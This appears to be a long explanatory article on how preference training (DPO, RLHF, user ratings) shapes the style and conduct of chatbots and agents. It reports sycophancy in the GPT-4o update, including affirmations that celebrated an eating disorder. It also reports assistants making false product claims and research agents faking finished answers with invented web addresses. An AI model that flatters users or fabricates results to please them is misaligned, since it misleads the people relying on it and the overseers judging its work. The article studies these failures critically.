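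Preference data seems to discourage questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) reports that 13.77% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback contain a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. The researchers also trained Mistral 7B on this data with DPO and tested ten checkpoints on emotional-support conversations. As training went on, the model agreed less with human helpers about when to ask a follow-up question, check its understanding or acknowledge what someone had said. This was a single training run. Clarifying questions appeared in under 1% of replies both before and after DPO, so the finding is more about timing than about a loss of clarifying questions.

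In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that early judgments can mislead. They used DPO to train two versions of a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B. A larger model stood in for customers and labeled which conversations it preferred. For one version, it judged the conversations as soon as they ended, while for the other it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required resolution. Then 200 people tried the assistants.

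| Measure | Immediate labels | Hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no difference between the two. But the harm came largely from false claims about products, so many of the pleasing replies were unacceptable by any standard. The task also involved a single purchase, not dozens of steps. The experiment is strong evidence about when to ask for a judgment, but weaker evidence about tone or length.

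One remedy is to wait one more turn before labelling a reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, simulated several users who asked the same ambiguous question but wanted different answers. A clarifying question was preferred if it led to the right final answer for more of these users than a direct answer did. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. Across three base models, the versions trained on these labels scored 4% to 5% better at finding each user's intended answer than the versions trained on labels that judged only the reply itself.

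### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. To score a reply $m$, they have a language model play the user and continue the conversation several times, and then take the average

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations}}\big[\text{task score} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\,1) + \text{engagement}\big]$$

The task score depends on the final document, program or solution. The second term penalises conversations that take a lot of reading and writing, with λ setting the penalty per token. Another model rates engagement. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation.

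In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also deletes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. Another first asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the forward-looking reward was much higher for the questions because they led to a correct program.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with these rewards and tested it with simulated users. The table shows the version that used online DPO.

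| Measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per mathematics conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

These gains are useful, though the model still failed most of the tasks. Wu and colleagues also tested reply-level preferences more directly, on document writing. Versions trained with rewards for the immediate reply alone did worse on document quality, length and engagement than the forward-looking ones.

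In a study with 201 people who each wrote a document with an assistant, *CollabLLM* raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. The study didn't include a version trained on immediate rewards, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from rewarding replies for their later effects.

On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant complained that the assistant "asked me to repeat information I had already given it." An agent that asks a needless question at every fourth step would also delay the task.

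### Rewards for single turns

Simulating the future of every reply takes a lot of computing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, divide the final result among the turns instead. They train a second model to predict from a whole conversation whether it will end well. This model's score for a turn has the same form as DPO's reward. In one version of the method, turn $k$ with score $s_k$ receives this share of the final reward $R$:

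$$R_k = R \cdot \frac{e^{s_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\eta}}$$

The setting η controls how unequal the shares are. With η at 1 and a final reward of 0.8, three turns that score 1, 0 and 0 get 0.46, 0.17 and 0.17. In a mathematics tutoring example, the method soon gave most credit to the first reply, which cleared up an ambiguity in the student's question. In tests with simulated users on tutoring, document writing and medical advice, the method did better than giving every turn the same reward.

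Poorly chosen rewards for individual turns can be worse than none. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* that plausible rewards for each turn lowered the performance of tool-using customer-service agents by up to 14 percentage points. To avoid this, they first check recorded runs to see which rewards actually distinguish good runs from bad ones. A shop that gave its agent a point for every friendly message would risk the same problem, because failed runs can be friendly too.

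A higher average can also come from improvement on only some tasks. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) presents FACA, a method that treats the user's next turn as more than context. Across three training runs of each method with Qwen3-14B, FACA completed 460 to 477 of 818 customer-service tasks, compared with 364 to 367 for ordinary online reinforcement learning. Each method's results varied little between runs, so the gain is real. But all of it came from the telecom tasks, and the two methods performed about the same on the rest.

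Thomson's second DPO stage applied preferences to an agent's decisions. The agent does research by planning, searching, condensing documents and writing a report. Chen, Parker and colleagues recorded runs, stopped them at important decisions, and had several models continue from the same point. They used three rules to pick the better continuation:

- For planning and research decisions, they chose the output of a model that generally did better research.
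- Where a search was necessary, they chose a continuation that searched over one that answered from memory.
- For condensing and reporting, they chose the version with better support in the sources, and dropped pairs whose scores were close.

The second rule deals with an extreme case of a reply that pleases the reader immediately. Every model the team tested sometimes wrote an answer that looked finished without searching, and a typical such answer cited seven invented web addresses. A reader who didn't follow the links might have rated it highly.

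The agent stage was short, with 67 training steps compared with 382 in the general stage. The team also used a lower learning rate and a stronger pull towards the reference model, to protect what the model had already learned. On held-out tasks, the model earned higher rewards after both stages than before them, whether it had one attempt or many. That comparison combines the two stages, so it doesn't show what the agent stage added. It also doesn't show that general preference training had caused the missing searches, which appeared in every model.

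### The missing experiment

Direct evidence on style is limited because none of these studies trained a model on pairs of acceptable replies that differed only in style and then measured its success on long tasks. *CapTrack* and *Thomson* used preference data in which the replies differed in many ways, and the tests of early judgments used short conversations.

To fill the gap, researchers could start with one model that already works as an agent and train separate copies to prefer short, long or warm replies. The two replies in each training pair would state the same facts and contain no tool calls. A control copy would train for equally long on the same pairs with random labels, to separate the effect of style from that of further training. Each copy would then use the same tools and instructions to attempt tasks that take about 50 steps and have results a program can check.

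The researchers should record the share of unreadable actions, the length of messages, the number of turns before the first useful action and the final result. If a copy did worse than the control, they could repeat its runs with one problem removed. Software could repair malformed tool calls, or another model could shorten old messages without changing their facts. If repairing the calls closed most of the gap in success with the control, format errors would be the main cause. If neither change helped, the researchers would next examine the agent's decisions, including promises and questions that delayed the task.

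If the control succeeds 60% of the time, such an experiment would need about 1,500 independent runs of each copy to reliably detect a fall to 55%. It would also need several training runs for each style, because the results of whole-run DPO in the *Agentic-DPO* experiments varied a lot between training runs.

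## Evidence from deployed systems and developers' practice

Companies that run chatbots often change their models' style for millions of users. They seldom publish enough to replace a controlled experiment, but deployment can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The same month, a version of Meta's Llama 4 that gave long answers full of emoji ranked second on Arena, while the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

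### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The company wanted the default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective". Users complained that the model flattered them, and some replies were worse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them.

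OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but praised OpenAI's longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025).

According to the longer account, OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning that combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, consistency with the Model Spec and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks users' ratings probably amplified the shift towards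 sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how new weights could have this effect. Suppose a customer wrongly insists that the shop can still change an address after the parcel has left. A reply that corrects the customer scores 1 point higher than one that agrees on the primary signal, but 2 points lower on the signal from user ratings. With weights of 80% on the primary signal and 20% on user ratings, the correction leads by 0.4 points overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, the agreeable reply leads by 0.2. At β = 0.1, optimal training would multiply the odds of the correction by about 55 in the first case and divide them by about 7 in the second.

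Thumbs ratings also contain less information than preference pairs. The user rates a single answer, so a thumbs-up doesn't show that the answer was better than an alternative. Users also usually rate an answer before acting on its advice, and in the shopping-assistant experiment, ratings collected this early didn't reveal the harm.

OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because users had reacted well, and later called that decision wrong. Besides changing in style, the model had become more willing to endorse bad ideas, which a developer could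 easily miss by treating tone as a harmless matter of taste.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. To limit the damage quickly, it changed the system prompt that night, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to let personality problems block future releases, even when the measured results look good.

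### How much rests on OpenAI's word

Users' transcripts are independent evidence that the updated model flattered people. Almost everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI alone, including the new reward signal, the weakening of the primary one, the test results and the testers' doubts. The company had little reason to falsely admit that it overrode its own testers, since the admission was embarrassing. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative, and OpenAI calls it an early assessment.

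Neither account mentions a training run without the thumbs data, which would have shown whether that signal mattered. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because the first account describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training and the second as an addition in this update.

OpenAI said that withdrawing the update brought back more balanced answers, so something in the update probably caused the flattery. The case is good evidence that a harmful shift in tone can pass a leading company's tests and reach a service with 500 million weekly users. But because the update combined several changes and OpenAI gave no figures for how often the model flattered users before and after it, the case doesn't show how large the shift was or how much of it came from user ratings.

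A smaller incident followed in June 2025, and its cause is even less certain. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI had intended to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. OpenAI didn't explain the increase in the note. If the answers became longer, the monitoring software may have had more text to flag, but the change could also have made the content worse.

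### A Llama 4 model tuned for Arena

Meta's April 2025 launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison quotes, cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The score put the model in second place. After users questioned the result, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. In those comparisons, the model consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

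Arena said, in a statement that Willison also reproduces, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Arena revised its policies and tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. But Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the platform had not specifically forbidden customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta failed to tell readers that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download.

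The ranks are ambiguous evidence that style wins votes, though the case is often taken as proof. When Arena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental model fell only from second to fifth, still far above the downloadable version. Either the adjustment missed much of what voters liked, or the two models differed in more than layout. Ranks also exaggerate some differences, because neighbouring models often have very close scores, as The Decoder notes. Meta's description of the experimental model as optimised for chat doesn't specify what training produced its style.

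### How style control adjusts the rankings

Arena calls this adjustment style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that it adds four style features to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(s_a - s_b + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the strengths of the two models. The four values of $z$ measure how the answers differ in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates both the strengths and the weights $\gamma$ from the votes. It can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others.

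For length, $z$ is based on the difference in tokens divided by the total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The warm paragraph C, with 50 tokens, and the sentence A, with 20, differ by 0.43. If C wins 60% of the votes and the weight on length is 0.5, length accounts for about 0.21 of C's margin of 0.41 in log-odds. Without the effect of length, C would win about 55% of the time.

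When Arena introduced style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features, which fits estimates of voters' tastes from later Arena votes.

Style control can remove credit that a model deserved, so the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that longer answers may also be better, for example when they explain the reasoning behind a result. The ordinary score is more useful for predicting which model people will choose if its style is left unchanged, while the adjusted score is more useful to a developer who plans to set the length and layout by instruction.

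Arena later added the number of emoji in each answer and a Gemini model's rating of the answer's tone. With these features included, the experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 dropped in rank and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose, so some of the Llama model's remaining lead probably came from its cheerfulness.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These appear to be raw win rates, so they may partly reflect which models wrote cheerfully. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun.

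The effect of style also depends on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, because style affected votes differently in search. In May 2026, Arena began correcting for a bias in comparisons that interrupt an existing conversation, where models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies. Perhaps people like a reply that sounds like the rest of the conversation.

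Arena's leaderboard for agents, which opened in June 2026, combines votes with records of users' behaviour, such as whether they download the agent's files, ask it to try again or express disapproval. These behavioural signals can also mislead. Until September 2026, one of them gave models credit for fixing a mistake after a user's correction, but none for getting the task right the first time.

### Settings, and a default that keeps changing

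In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised a choice of personalities. By January 2026, ChatGPT users could select a base style and tone and separately adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. They could also write custom instructions, for example to ask for shorter answers.

Most people probably never open such a menu, so the default still matters. OpenAI changed the default repeatedly in the first five months of 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's release notes and, for the May 5 change, on Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

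| Date in 2026 | Model | Intended change in style |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "If you want…" |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer gratuitous emoji |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |

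Raters and reward models often favour long responses and lists, and OpenAI was now trying to reduce both. This is consistent with training having exaggerated a mild preference, as the theory predicts at a low β. But OpenAI didn't explain in the notes where the habits came from, and users' tastes may have changed as they saw more such responses.

OpenAI made at least the January change by editing the system prompt, and may not have retrained the model. Even a company that can retrain its models sometimes finds it more convenient to change their tone with an instruction.

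In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons by default because users preferred faster responses. People who want more reasoning can choose a higher level. Users notice speed more easily than missed errors, and the experiments on shorter reasoning found that performance fell most on hard problems. Asking users whether they like the faster version would therefore not be enough to test this change.

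### Fewer written rules about style

OpenAI has also changed its written policy on style. In September 2025 it expanded the Model Spec's guidance on the default personality, and thirteen months later it retired most of the detailed style guidance.

According to Newsroom America's summary of the October 2026 edition, the model should adapt its style to what people prefer. A new subsection covers how it should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand those preferences. Objectivity has stronger protection. Users and developers can explicitly ask the model to argue for a particular view, but it should not adopt one merely because it expects the user to like it.

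The shipping agent may therefore give a terse reply to a customer who writes tersely, even if the customer didn't ask for one. But it should not agree that the address can still be changed just because the customer sounds certain. The GPT-4o update failed to distinguish matching a user's style from agreeing with a user's claims.

Style and substance are not always easy to separate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that OpenAI removed or played down principles such as kindness, curiosity and love of humanity under the heading of style guidance. The objection has some force, because kindness can affect what a model tells a worried person as well as how it words the reply. But the new version makes care one of its five values, and Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar overall.

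Fewer rules may make preference data harder to label. A rule against needless lists gives a labeler or a model judge a clear test. A rule that responses should suit the person requires information about that person, and a judge without it may fall back on personal taste. Training pairs would need to include the relevant context, as they did in the experiment with privacy-minded phone users.

OpenAI has said it is exploring new ways to teach the Spec's values and will share results later. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company admits its models do not yet fully follow the document. The new edition is therefore evidence of what OpenAI wants, but only weak evidence of how its models behave.

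### Preference methods in current use

DPO remains one of several standard options for developers who train their own models. In each round of the process Lambert outlined in November 2026, a reward model or language-model judge scores the model's new answers. The developer then trains the model with DPO, PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT) or rejection sampling, which keeps only the best answers for further training.

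The newest recipes, which merge several specialist models into one, may make preference training less visible by moving it to an earlier stage. Lambert notes that developers train the specialists with older kinds of recipe before the final model learns from those specialists. If a specialist learns from comparisons to favor long answers, the final model could inherit that preference without ever training on a preference pair. Some developers also still use DPO directly on large open-weight models, as Thomson Reuters did when adapting Qwen3.5-397B.

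Lambert cites estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Much of this computing probably goes to long tasks. Lambert also presents Microsoft AI figures showing that the median instruction-following attempt took two minutes and one turn, while the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

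When a language model grades open-ended answers, a bias toward certain formats can affect its grades even if the rubric tells it to judge accuracy or completeness. Developers therefore have good reason to test a grader on pairs of answers that differ only in style before using its grades for training.

OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, which removed one convenient way for businesses that don't train their own models to use DPO. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, existing customers could still start training jobs for some months, and their finished models would keep working until OpenAI retired the base models. The DPO service supported only text and three versions of GPT-4.1. Its training data could compare only single replies, so it could not train an agent on whole runs.

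The documentation also shows how easily preference can be confused with correctness. Its instructions call for a "correct and incorrect example response" for each prompt. In the sample pair, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer describes the clouds and gives the day's high and low temperatures, while the other says only that it is not particularly cold. The second answer is vague, but it is correct if the day is mild. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to be more specific, to write longer answers, or both.

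To get the result of the Good Vibes Corp exercise today, a shop could put its house style in the system prompt or run DPO on an open-weight model. The second option gives the shop control over β and the training data, but also makes it responsible for safety tests. OpenAI's service checked every fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harmful content and blocked those that failed too often. None of these categories covered false promises about deliveries, so the shop would have needed its own test for those even with OpenAI's service.
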